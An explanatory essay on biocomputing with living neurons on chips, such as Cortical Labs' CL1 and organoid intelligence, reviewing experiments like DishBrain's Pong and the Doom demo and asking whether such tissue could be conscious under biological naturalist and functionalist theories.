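# Organoid Intelligence and Biocomputing: Sentience Risk under Biological and Functionalist Theories of Consciousness

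## Living neurons used as computers, and why theories of consciousness disagree about them

Biocomputing uses living neural tissue to process information for tasks that people set. The tissue is usually human neurons grown from stem cells in a laboratory and kept on a chip with a few dozen electrodes. Software sends the neurons data as small electrical pulses, and the electrodes pick up the pulses that the cells fire in return. Neuroscientists have kept neurons on chips like this for decades, mostly to study how networks of cells respond to stimulation, but companies have only recently begun to sell the technology. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells a self-contained unit called the CL1 and rents out time on others over the internet. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, offers remote access to its neurons through its Neuroplatform. A related research programme, organoid intelligence, tries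 to obtain learning and computation from brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of neural tissue.

Nobody has shown that any of this tissue has experiences, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether it could. People who tie consciousness to life tend to dismiss conscious computer programs but find living human neurons much harder to dismiss. People who tie it to how a system is organised tend to be open to conscious programs but see very little reason to think a dish of cells is conscious.

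### The terms of the dispute

A being is conscious if it has any subjective experience at all. The bar is low: the definition requires no thought, no language and no sense of self. Sentience is narrower. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and valence is the name for that good or bad quality, so pain has negative valence and relief has positive valence. A creature that saw colours but never felt better or worse about anything would be conscious without being sentient. Most of the ethical worry about cultured neurons concerns sentience, since a system that cannot feel bad cannot suffer. (Some authors use the word much more thinly. The 2022 paper on cultured neurons that played the video game Pong has "exhibit sentience" in its title, and its authors meant roughly that the cells responded adaptively to input.)

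The substrate of a process is the physical material it runs in, such as silicon or living cells. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and what its parts do, and that the substrate does not matter in itself. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes avoidance, distress and lasting wariness. Computational functionalism adds that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so a program of the right kind would be conscious on any machine that ran it.

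Biological naturalists hold that only living systems can be conscious, though some living systems may not be. Biopsychism is the view that all living systems are conscious. A biopsychist would therefore consider a dish of living neurons conscious without examining it, and would say the same of a dish of living yeast. A biological naturalist would first need a further account of which living things are conscious.

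### From a blood sample to a chip full of neurons

*This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* (Information Age) describes donated blood as the starting material for a CL1, and *Brain Cells on a Computer Chip Offer Advanced Medical Treatments* (Discover Magazine) adds skin cells. Laboratory staff reprogram these adult cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any tissue. The stem cells also keep dividing, so one donation can supply cells for a very large number of chips.

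*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, gives the fullest account of the next steps. The researchers made cortical neurons, the kind found in the brain's outer layer, using chemicals that block several of the signals that turn stem cells into other tissues. They used a separate protocol to make neurons of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They froze the cells in liquid nitrogen after 30 days (cortical) or 40 days (hippocampal), thawed them when a chip was ready, and used only batches in which more than 90% of the cells had survived.

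The chip is a microelectrode array, a plate of small electrodes that can both stimulate neurons and record from them. Zhou and colleagues used arrays with 60 electrodes and coated them with two substances that neurons stick to. They placed a five-microlitre drop, about the size of a raindrop, on each array, containing 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons. Some chips had first received a layer of 70,000 astrocytes, the brain's support cells; on others, a silicone ring kept the neurons near the electrodes. A week later, the team treated the cultures for one day with a drug that stops cells from dividing. The team let them mature for 60 days at body temperature, replacing half of the liquid three times a week, before testing what the cultures could do. The researchers chose the cell types and where to place them, but the neurons grew their own connections during those weeks.

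Neurons outside a body die quickly without care, so most of the rest of the device is there to keep them alive. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's typical hardware as a life support system plus equipment for recording and stimulation. In the CL1, the life support filters out waste, controls the temperature, mixes gases and pumps the liquid around, according to Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, quoted in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. People still do some of this work. In most of the experimental groups that Zhou and colleagues ran, the CL1 served as a small incubator and somebody changed the liquid by hand every day. At the Singapore installation, technicians feed the cells every three days with sugar, micronutrients and buffers that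 keep the acidity steady.

### Data in, spikes out

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, which a nearby electrode registers as a small jump in voltage. Software logs each jump it detects as a spike, with a time and an electrode number. A culture of 200,000 neurons on 60 electrodes has more than 3,000 neurons per electrode, so the record is a coarse sample of the tissue's activity.

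Signals sent to the neurons are simpler to control. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the programming interface that Cortical Labs built for the CL1. A customer writes a few lines of Python to choose the electrodes and set the strength, duration and direction of the current. A typical pulse is two millionths of an ampere for 200 microseconds in one direction, then the same in the other. The customer can repeat it in bursts at up to 200 pulses a second. The same program can check for new spikes up to 25,000 times a second and respond to each one with a pulse. In the paper's sample log, the response pulse starts four or five sampling steps after the spike, or 160 to 200 microseconds. Hogan and colleagues guarantee exact timing for the pulses but explicitly make no guarantee about the biological response, which differs from trial to trial.

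So a biocomputer has an ordinary computer at each end and living tissue in the middle. Zhou and colleagues write this as a chain of three functions:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the data, e is the encoder that turns data into pulses, b is whatever the biological network does with those pulses (the only step carried out by living cells), d is the decoder that turns spikes back into data, and y is the result.

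Their own experiment shows what each part amounts to. A simulated agent moves about a small grid looking for food, and a sensor reports whether the smell is strongest to the left (−1), straight ahead (0), or to the right or behind (+1). The encoder converts that number into a pulse rate by a straight-line rule:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

One of the settings that worked best has a minimum of 4 pulses a second and a maximum of 40, which turns the three readings into 4, 22 and 40 pulses a second. Every electrode in the input region delivers the same rate. The decoder then counts spikes in three other regions of the chip, corrects each count for how active that region was beforehand, and moves the agent forward, left or right according to which region has the highest corrected count. After each step, the cells receive feedback in the form of regular bursts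 if the move helped, or irregular pulses on randomly chosen electrodes if it did not. The new position produces a new sensor reading, and the cycle starts again. This is called a closed loop because the tissue's activity changes an environment whose new state comes back to the tissue as stimulation.

Images need a different code. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) worked from Dresden, using a CL1 in Melbourne to classify handwritten zeros and ones. They averaged each 28-by-28-pixel image down to 4 by 4, which gave one brightness value for each of sixteen electrodes. In the scheme that worked best, brightness set the gaps between pulses in a short burst. A decoder was first trained on the culture's responses to labelled digits. It then classified each image as a zero or a one based on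 where on the chip the earliest response appeared.

The culture receives only pulses at certain places and times, and it responds by firing. The digit and the food exist only in the software that encodes the input and decodes the output. That software can also account for much of the performance. Zhou and colleagues kept their encoder and decoder fixed during each trial so that any improvement had to come from the tissue, whereas the Dresden decoder was a trained classifier. Functionalists judge a system by what it does, so it matters a good deal to them whether "the system" is the culture alone or the culture together with its computer.

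### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

Zhou and colleagues worked with neural cultures, which are living neurons kept outside a body, usually in a flat layer on a dish or chip. The cells had been separated before plating, which destroyed any larger structure the tissue had. A brain organoid grows in three dimensions and reproduces some features of the developing brain, such as zones in which different cell types form in sequence. An assembloid consists of two or more organoids, or an organoid and other specialised cells, joined so that they connect. Researchers might, for example, fuse tissue resembling the cortex with tissue resembling a deeper region to study the fibres that grow between them.

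FinalSpark's tissue is between the flat layer and the organoid. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey also led by Schottlender, lists it as three-dimensional spheroids, small balls of human cortical neurons, on a microelectrode array. The survey describes the CL1's tissue as separated cells in two- or three-dimensional cultures.

Publicity for these machines blurs the distinction between organoids and flat cultures of neurons. NUS Medicine (2026) referred to "brain-like organoids" when it announced the Singapore prototype, and Electronics Online's *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne* also uses the word "organoids", although Cortical Labs' own technical paper describes flat cultures. This matters because much of the ethical literature concerns organoids, and arguments that depend on their brain-like architecture do not apply to a layer of neurons without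 it.

### What is on sale

A CL1 costs US$35,000, or US$20,000 each in a rack of thirty, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. Customers can also rent access through the Cortical Cloud service and run code on the neurons from a web browser. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* page advertises the service with the words "no lab or device required". TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gave a price of US$300 a week, about US$1,300 a month. By August 2026 the price had reached US$2,200 a month, about half of what large cloud companies charge for a high-end AI chip, according to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore’s newest data centre needs to be fed*.

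The neurons last up to six months, according to Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1*, and then the owner has to replace them. An installation that keeps 120 units running therefore uses at least 240 cultures a year, which is relevant to how many systems might be at stake.

Cortical Labs had been building up racks of CL1s in Melbourne since September 2025, according to Information Age. In March 2026 it presented them as a "Bio Data Centre" of 120 units, which now runs its cloud service. The service has around 20 paying customers, according to The Straits Times, including universities and corporate research arms, which use it for experiments in robotics and gaming. The company set up a second site, a rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore, with the university's medical school and the data-centre operator DayOne. Accounts of its opening date vary because the rack went live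 on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times, but the partners showed it to guests on 6 August and the university announced it on 17 August. The Singapore units serve the partners' own research for now. The partners hope to reach 1,000 units, if regulators agree and the energy and safety tests go well.

Hon Weng Chong, the founder and chief executive of Cortical Labs, promotes the machines for problems where data are scarce and conditions keep changing, such as guiding a robot through a crowded building. He concedes that silicon is far better at fast, exact, repeatable calculation. Outsiders can't yet check his claims very well because there are no published benchmarks comparing the Singapore rack with ordinary servers, as IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) pointed out. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne*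 (2026) put any challenge to mainstream chips years or decades away.

Power use is the selling point that gets the most attention. Zhou and colleagues logged the power draw of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, with 98% of readings between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. The 30 watts reported by The Straits Times and Electronics Online is therefore slightly high, and IO+'s figure of 25 watts is close. Chong's remark that a unit uses less power than a handheld calculator cannot be right, since a pocket calculator runs for years on a button battery. IO+ also gives 800 to 1,000 watts for a complete rack, and the trade site ChannelLife gives nearly the same range, 850 to 1,000 watts, for a rack of thirty. Twenty units at the measured median should need about 450 watts.

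Comparisons with graphics chips deserve more suspicion. Electronics Online compares the CL1 with a graphics processor that draws "up to 6000 W", while The Straits Times gives a maximum of 700 watts for Nvidia's H100, a high-end AI chip. More importantly, low wattage is weak evidence of efficiency unless we know how much computing is done with that power. Zhou and colleagues decline to compare the culture with silicon on operations per watt because nobody knows how to count a neuron's operations.

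FinalSpark's Neuroplatform also offers remote access, but it uses spheroids, while Cortical Labs uses mostly flat layers. Schottlender and colleagues name the two as the commercial platforms that have made this technology available to researchers without their own cell laboratories.

### Two hundred thousand neurons, or eight hundred thousand

Published counts of the neurons in a CL1 differ by a factor of four. HotHardware, TechRadar and Discover Magazine all give 800,000, as do Schottlender and colleagues, who had used one. IO+ multiplies that figure by the 20 units in Singapore to get 16 million neurons there. Information Age gives around 200,000 per unit and The Straits Times "at least" 200,000, which would make the Singapore total about 4 million. Neither NUS Medicine's announcement nor the company's product page gives a count.

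The best evidence is the laboratory protocol in the Cortical Labs and Honda paper, which supports the lower figure. The team placed 200,000 neurons on each chip with mixed cell types. For cultures with only cortical neurons, they left out the hippocampal half, so they may have placed as few as 100,000. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many cells were alive when the experiments began two months later. Some will have died, and the survivors are unlikely to have quadrupled because the drug used in the second week stops cell division.

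The higher figure may come from DishBrain, the CL1's predecessor, which was used for the Pong experiment. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) gives about 800,000 neurons for that experiment, and TechSpot, in *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*, noted that recent reports on the CL1 give a lower count than the coverage of DishBrain did. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Cortical Labs could also plate its rental units more densely than the ones in its research paper, and the wording "at least" would be consistent with that. Until the company publishes a count, the figures to use are about 200,000 cells plated per unit and about 4 million in Singapore.

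Under almost any theory of consciousness, each culture should be assessed separately, because the neurons in Singapore are in twenty boxes with no nerve fibres running between them. The rack's total of 16 million neurons therefore matters less than IO+'s comparison to a frog's brain suggests, since a frog's neurons form one connected network. A culture of 200,000 neurons has about one 430,000th of the 86 billion in a human brain, and a culture of 800,000 has less than one 100,000th.

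### Where the theories part company

A large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text, can hold a conversation, write software and describe feelings it may or may not have. A culture of living neurons can do none of this. At best, it can steer a dot around a grid or, in the best-known demonstrations, play a simple video game rather badly. If ability were the measure, the language model would clearly be the greater concern.

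Biological naturalists hold that only living things can be conscious. This rules out the language model, however well it talks, because it runs on silicon and nothing in it is alive. The culture meets the requirement because it consists of living human neurons, the same kind of cell involved in every human experience. This doesn't show that the culture is conscious, since life is only a precondition on this view, but the objection to the language model doesn't apply to it. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist and leading advocate of the view, therefore takes the possibility of consciousness more seriously in organoids than in language models.

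A functionalist comparing the same pair does not consider the neurons more likely to be conscious just because they are living cells. On this view, consciousness depends on how the parts work together, for example whether they make information available throughout the system or keep track of the system's own states. A flat layer of neurons that receives a handful of pulse rates has little capacity for such functions. Whether a language model has them is disputed, and a functionalist would not rule them out because of the material it runs on.

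| | On biological naturalism | On functionalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital language model** | Not conscious, because not alive | Open; depends on its organisation |
| **Neural culture on a chip** | Cannot be dismissed; alive, but life alone is not enough | Unlikely at present size and organisation |

The table simplifies both positions. Functionalists disagree about which functions matter for consciousness, and some are as confident as any biological naturalist that today's language models lack them. Biological naturalists disagree about what consciousness requires besides life. One who thinks it requires a body to maintain, or particular brain structures, could consider a flat culture of neurons as unlikely to be conscious as a functionalist does. A biopsychist would change the table's lower left cell to an unqualified yes. Some theories fit neither column. Integrated information theory,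 for example, identifies consciousness with a physical system's irreducible cause-effect structure, so its supporters examine the chip or tissue itself, regardless of whether it is alive or what program it is running.

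## What cultured neurons have been shown to learn

A chip of neurons can get better at a task in two ways. The neurons may change so that the same pulses produce more useful firing, or the neurons may stay the same while the software around them gets better at choosing pulses and reading spikes. Only the first is learning by the tissue, though both look the same in a video of the finished performance.

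Research on learning in cultured neurons began long before anyone sold a biocomputer. According to Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999, and Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated fighter jet in 2004. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) describes perhaps the simplest demonstration of learning by the tissue itself. When a culture could stop the stimulation by firing, the time it took to do so fell quickly and stayed low, but the time never settled when the pulses came at random regardless of what the neurons did.

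### Pong

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues ran at Cortical Labs with academic partners and described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They connected flat cultures of cortical neurons to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The cultures from mouse embryos had about 800,000 cells per chip and were ready after about 10 days. Those from human stem cells had about a million, and most were ready after about 80 days.

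The software recorded from 1,024 of the chip's 26,400 electrodes and used eight to deliver information about the game. The active electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated how close it was, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted spikes in two "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip and moved the paddle up or down depending on which region was more active. The software corrected for naturally more active regions, but nobody trained the decoder, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

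When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage, then a four-second pause, and the ball set off again in a random direction. (The choice of feedback came from the free energy principle, a theory on which living systems act to keep their inputs predictable.)

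Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was rally length, the number of hits before a miss.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | Yes |
| Living neurons that received no stimulation | 42, from 20 cultures | No |
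| Chips with nutrient liquid but no cells | 80, from 6 chips | No |
| Random numbers in a simulation | 38, from 3 starting seeds | No |

In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neurons had longer rallies than every control group. They also missed the opening serve less often and had more rallies of over three hits than at the start. Human kidney cells, which aren't electrically active, showed no improvement. More paddle movement alone doesn't explain the neurons' success, since the random simulation moved the paddle most and did no better than the other controls.

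The human cultures, however, began the session playing worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The mouse cultures never missed significantly fewer serves than the empty chips did. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the human cultures had more long rallies than all the controls or only the simulation.

### How much the Pong result can bear

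The improvement in rally length had a test statistic of t = 10.44 for human neurons and t = 6.15 for mouse neurons. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives rough standardised effects of 0.9 and 0.6, which psychologists would call large and medium. These figures measure how consistently play improved, but the play was still poor. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), a follow-up on the same system, reports an average of 69 rallies per session. If those sessions also lasted 20 minutes, a typical rally lasted about nine seconds, after subtracting the eight seconds of feedback and pause that follow each miss.

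The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The p-value for the human cultures, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, comes from treating all 138 sessions as independent. But the sessions came from 11 cultures, and those from the same culture probably resemble one another, so the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 138. The investigators also knew which condition they were running and did not randomise the experiments, though they hid the labels where they could before the final analysis. These problems weaken the evidence but do not negate the effect.

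In a pilot study, the software counted some stimulation pulses as neural activity because the electrodes that record spikes also pick up those pulses. This error can make a chip with no cells on it appear to play. Kagan and colleagues found it much more reliable to ignore all motor readings whenever the system sent a pulse, and they did this in the main experiment.

Their second experiment is better evidence that feedback mattered. Over 486 sessions, they compared the standard feedback with two alternatives. In one, a miss led to silence and then a restart. In the other, a miss had no consequence, and the ball bounced off the back wall and stayed in play. Only the cultures with standard feedback improved during the session, though those that got silence outperformed those that got no feedback. So to improve, the cultures needed their firing to affect what came next, as well as information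 about the ball.

The experiment lacked a control in which a culture received exactly the stimulation that another culture's activity had produced, with no influence over it. The three feedback conditions differed in the amount and pattern of stimulation, as well as in whether it depended on the cells' behaviour. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their conclusions tentative, and suggest testing decoupled stimulation in future work.

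The team also tested cultures over several days and found no robust improvement from one day to the next. The cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this would be expected of cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory.

The 2024 follow-up compared the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. The researchers gave the algorithms 70 rallies of training to match the cultures. The review *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025) concludes that neurons learn faster when training data are limited. That is a fair summary, but such algorithms normally train on far more than 70 rallies, and the comparison doesn't show which would play better with longer training. The follow-up and *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency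 in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later comparison of the same kind, both used DishBrain, so neither is an independent replication.

### When the decoder does the learning

Much of the other work in biocomputing uses reservoir computing, which works even if the tissue learns nothing. Two equations describe it:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = W x(t)

Here u(t) is the input at time t, such as a pattern of pulses, and x(t) is the state of the tissue, in practice a list of spike counts from the electrodes. The function f describes how the tissue gets from one state to the next. It is complicated, and nobody adjusts it. The output y(t) is a weighted sum of the spike counts, and training consists of choosing the weights W. Software uses ordinary regression to find the weights that bring y(t) closest to the right answers on a set of examples.

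The tissue still helps by combining inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For example, no weighted sum of two pulses can detect when exactly one has arrived, because each pulse alone must raise the total while both together must not. But if neurons A and B each respond to a different pulse and neuron C fires only when both arrive, then A + B − 2C gives 1 for either pulse alone and 0 for both or neither. A random network contains many neurons that happen to act like C, and the software only has to find them. The tissue also has a short memory, since each state depends on the one before. This helps with sounds, because the response to the end of a word still depends partly on its beginning.

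Reservoir computing doesn't require neurons. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water as the reservoir and trained a readout to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one", so the learning took place in the readout rather than in the water.

Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a human brain organoid in place of the water. The review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* calls it a notable milestone for organoid intelligence. The researchers turned recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses, and trained a readout to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. They reported an accuracy of 78%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

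The organoid and the software together recognised voices 78% of the time. The organoid supplied the responses, and the software learned which responses went with which speaker. Determining how much the organoid contributed would require knowing how well the same readout does on the pulses alone. Cai and colleagues also claim that the tissue itself learned. They reported that repeated stimulation changed the organoid's connections and improved accuracy, and that a drug that blocks such changes prevented the improvement. If so, f was not entirely fixed, and the improvement was partly due to the organoid. Schottlender and colleagues also used a trained decoder to classify handwritten digits, so the credit for that result is shared too.

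### Balancing a pole and finding food

A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried to directly train mouse cortical organoids to balance a pole hinged on top of a simulated cart. Pulses sent to the organoid conveyed the pole's angle, and the organoid's firing pushed the cart left or right. This is a standard task in control engineering because the pole falls over without continual correction.

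The researchers also gave the organoids training signals, rapid bursts of pulses to selected neurons. In one condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm selected the neurons based on what had worked before. In another, the neurons were selected at random, and in a third there were no training signals. Most organoids did best with the algorithm's signals. The random condition makes this experiment a useful complement to DishBrain, because it gave organoids the same kind of bursts without the guidance. However, conventional software still played a large part in the training, since it selected the signals and learned from the results.

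In the food-finding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which used a fixed encoder and decoder, performance began to improve in the third episode, and the agents got better at choosing when to move forward. Firing was at first mostly near the electrodes that delivered the input, but by the fifth episode it had become more varied and reached further into the regions that controlled movement. This looks like learning by the tissue. However, the peak performance came from using the best settings for each culture, so it is better than we should expect from a culture and setting picked in advance.

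### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character clumsily wandered down corridors and fired at enemies, and often died, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said in the video that the neurons played "a lot like a beginner". The independent researcher Sean Cole wrote the code, which is public and shows what the neurons were doing much more clearly than the video does.

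Very little of the processing happened in the cultured neurons. DOOM Neuron, the documentation for Cole's project, describes software that reads the player's health, ammunition, position and speed directly from the game and tracks up to five enemies. An artificial neural network serves as the encoder, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains both the encoder and the decoder to get more reward from the game. Cole wrote in the code that "The CL1 device performs NO computation", referring to the device's conventional processor, which only passes signals to and from the cells (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*).

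So both ends of the system were learning, and Cole warned that his decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game without relying on the neurons. To guard against this, he used a decoder for the video that computes only a weighted sum of spike counts, with no constant term. He also wrote an option to replace the spikes with zeros or random numbers, and he reports in DOOM Neuron that there was "zero learning" in either case. He concludes from this that "the CL1 is doing the learning".

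Both tests show that information has to pass through the neurons, but not that the neurons learned. A weighted sum of zeros is zero, so with the spikes removed, every action gets the same score and the decoder has nothing to learn from. With random spikes, the decoder gets no information about the game. A piece of wire in place of the culture would also pass both tests. If the culture always responded to the same pulses in the same way, the encoder could learn which pulses make the decoder turn left, and play would improve without any change in the cells.

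To show that the cells learned, one would have to freeze the encoder and decoder together and see whether play still improved. Cole writes that rewards kept rising in testing after he froze the encoder, but he does not mention freezing the decoder as well. He gives no data for this test or for the runs without real spikes. The documentation has a table comparing the conditions, but it lists expected outcomes rather than results.

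Buntz, a journalist, tried the comparison himself. His agent got past a modest score in 27% of episodes with the signal intact, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. It never killed anything. He took the gap as evidence that the software was not simply ignoring its input. But as he acknowledges, he ran everything in software, without neurons. His result is therefore a bigger problem for Cole's argument than he suggests, because the agent did much better with the intact signal even though the system contained no living cells. The reason for the gap is unclear. Cole describes the spikes in the simulator he tested with as random. If Buntz used the same one, the gap may come from the scale of the numbers or from a few lucky runs, since results varied a great deal with the random seed.

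Neither Cole nor Cortical Labs appears to have published a controlled Doom result with living cells. The Doom demonstration shows that a CL1 can pass usable signals during a fast, complicated game. It is much weaker evidence of learning by neurons than the Pong experiment, even though Doom is the harder game.

### The word "sentience"

The DishBrain paper's title drew more argument than its statistics. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and concluded that a single layer of neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior".

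Many neuroscientists objected. In March 2023 *Neuron*, which had published the paper, carried a letter with thirty signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). The signatories described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, argued that it was legitimate, and disputed the paper's central claim. They objected to "goal-directed behavior" and "intelligence" as well as "sentience", according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had been friendlier when the paper came out, calling the work "super cool" in comments to the Science Media Centre, but she said that the dishes showed simple circuit responses and no science-fiction intelligence.

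The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), saying that they had meant to deflate the word "sentience". In the theory they work with, it has a technical meaning, just as "surprise" is a quantity from information theory and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They denied overselling the work and pointed out that researchers have used at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier studies that Balci and colleagues identified. The omission matters because the original DishBrain paper claimed to be the first to establish adaptive, goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish, while its reference list includes a 2008 paper on a cultured network in a "goal-directed learning task".

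The paper states a coherent technical definition of "sentience", but the definition is too broad. It includes a thermostat that learns a household's routine, since the thermostat responds to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Nobody worries about the thermostat's welfare. Most ethicists, and most people who see the word in a headline, take "sentience" to mean a capacity to feel. The confusion was predictable, and it reached the ethical literature, where *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, has "Silicon Sentience" in its subtitle.

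Both sides agreed that misunderstandings shouldn't drive the ethical debate. Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field develop standard definitions. A year later, Kagan and sixteen co-authors, including the organoid researchers Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova, followed up with *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (2024), which invites others to help settle the vocabulary. An agreed vocabulary would prevent some bad arguments, but it wouldn't show whether a culture feels anything.

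### Learning without experience

The Pong and pole-balancing experiments are reasonable evidence that cultured neurons can adapt to the consequences of their own firing. They can do so within minutes, and the flat cultures do so without any of the brain's architecture. The question is whether this adaptation is also a reason to think that the culture has subjective experience.

A fairly simple mechanism could explain the Pong result. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular burst after a hit may strengthen the connections that were just active, while the irregular pulses after a miss disrupt them. Patterns of firing that lead to hits would then survive more often than those that lead to misses. This would explain the behaviour without assuming that the neurons want to hit the ball or dislike the irregular pulses. It doesn't rule out such feelings, since we could also describe connections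 strengthening in a human brain without mentioning them.

Similar learning occurs in systems that few people suspect of having experiences. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* describes a simulated network of simple spiking units that learned to steer a virtual creature into a target area and keep it there. Rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from their brains can learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock, and the learning takes place in the isolated cord. Anyone who takes the Pong result as proof of experience has to accept these cases as proof too or explain why they are different.

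A functionalist can accept all this and still care about learning, because some more demanding kinds of learning may depend on the organisation that consciousness requires. Relearning a paddle game in every session is not an obvious example. A biological naturalist would reject the comparison with the simulated network because the network isn't alive. But on that view, concern about the culture doesn't depend on learning, so it would be just as strong if the culture had never returned a ball.

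## Why biological naturalism treats living tissue differently from silicon

Biological naturalists have to explain why being alive should matter to consciousness. Neurons and chips both receive and send signals, so a functionalist will ask what living material adds. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) gives the most developed answer so far. The paper is about AI and mentions the CL1 only in a footnote, as an example of hardware that has moved closer to biology, so most of its implications for cultured neurons have to be inferred. Seth also avoids the word "sentience" and argues about consciousness instead.

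### Why a neuron is hard to replace

Seth argues that a computer program can be conscious only if the right computation is enough for consciousness and consciousness can occur in some materials other than living tissue, including silicon. He calls the second condition substrate flexibility.

The best-known argument for substrate flexibility is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts, each of which responds to every input exactly as the original cell did. The person behaves as before. It seems odd that their experience would vanish when one particular cell was replaced, and nearly as odd that it would fade away while they kept talking normally about what they saw. The conclusion is that the silicon brain at the end must be conscious too.

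The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the material, then your experience would change during the operation, whether or not your behaviour did. Seth adds that no silicon part could respond exactly as a neuron does. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so a silicon substitute would need something like a metabolism to fire at the right moments. Neurons also signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a substitute would have to detect the gas at an unworkable number of places.

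Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects more generally that two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree. A substitute that fires a millisecond late does something slightly different, and over billions of cells the differences add up. David Chalmers, who developed the thought experiment in detail, has replied that neurons are noisy, so a substitute only has to stay within the range of responses the real cell might have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change as a result of their own activity, so small departures would compound over time.

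These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could make an exact replacement but, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges, they aren't reasons to think that the lost details matter to consciousness.

Another of Seth's arguments starts from a computational view of the mind. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls ordinary software "immortal" because it outlasts any particular machine and gives the same result on the next one. Keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0 takes constant error correction, which uses more energy than brains have available. So if brains compute at all, their computations are probably "mortal", or inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. The CL1 is a fairly literal example, because nobody knows how to copy what one culture has learned onto another chip before the culture's cells die.

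These problems apply to silicon but not to a culture of human neurons, because for the culture no one has to show that consciousness can occur in a new material.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

Seth distinguishes simulating a process from realising it, which means bringing it about. His example is a weather computer, which can simulate a storm in great detail without anything inside it getting wet. A simulation of a brain, however detailed, would be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

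In the discussion of *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Seth can accept this, because he already says that simulating a computation realises it. But the objection shows that the distinction between simulating something and realising it proves little by itself. Simulating consciousness would produce it if consciousness is like arithmetic, but not if it is like a storm. People who disagree about functionalism will disagree about which comparison is right.

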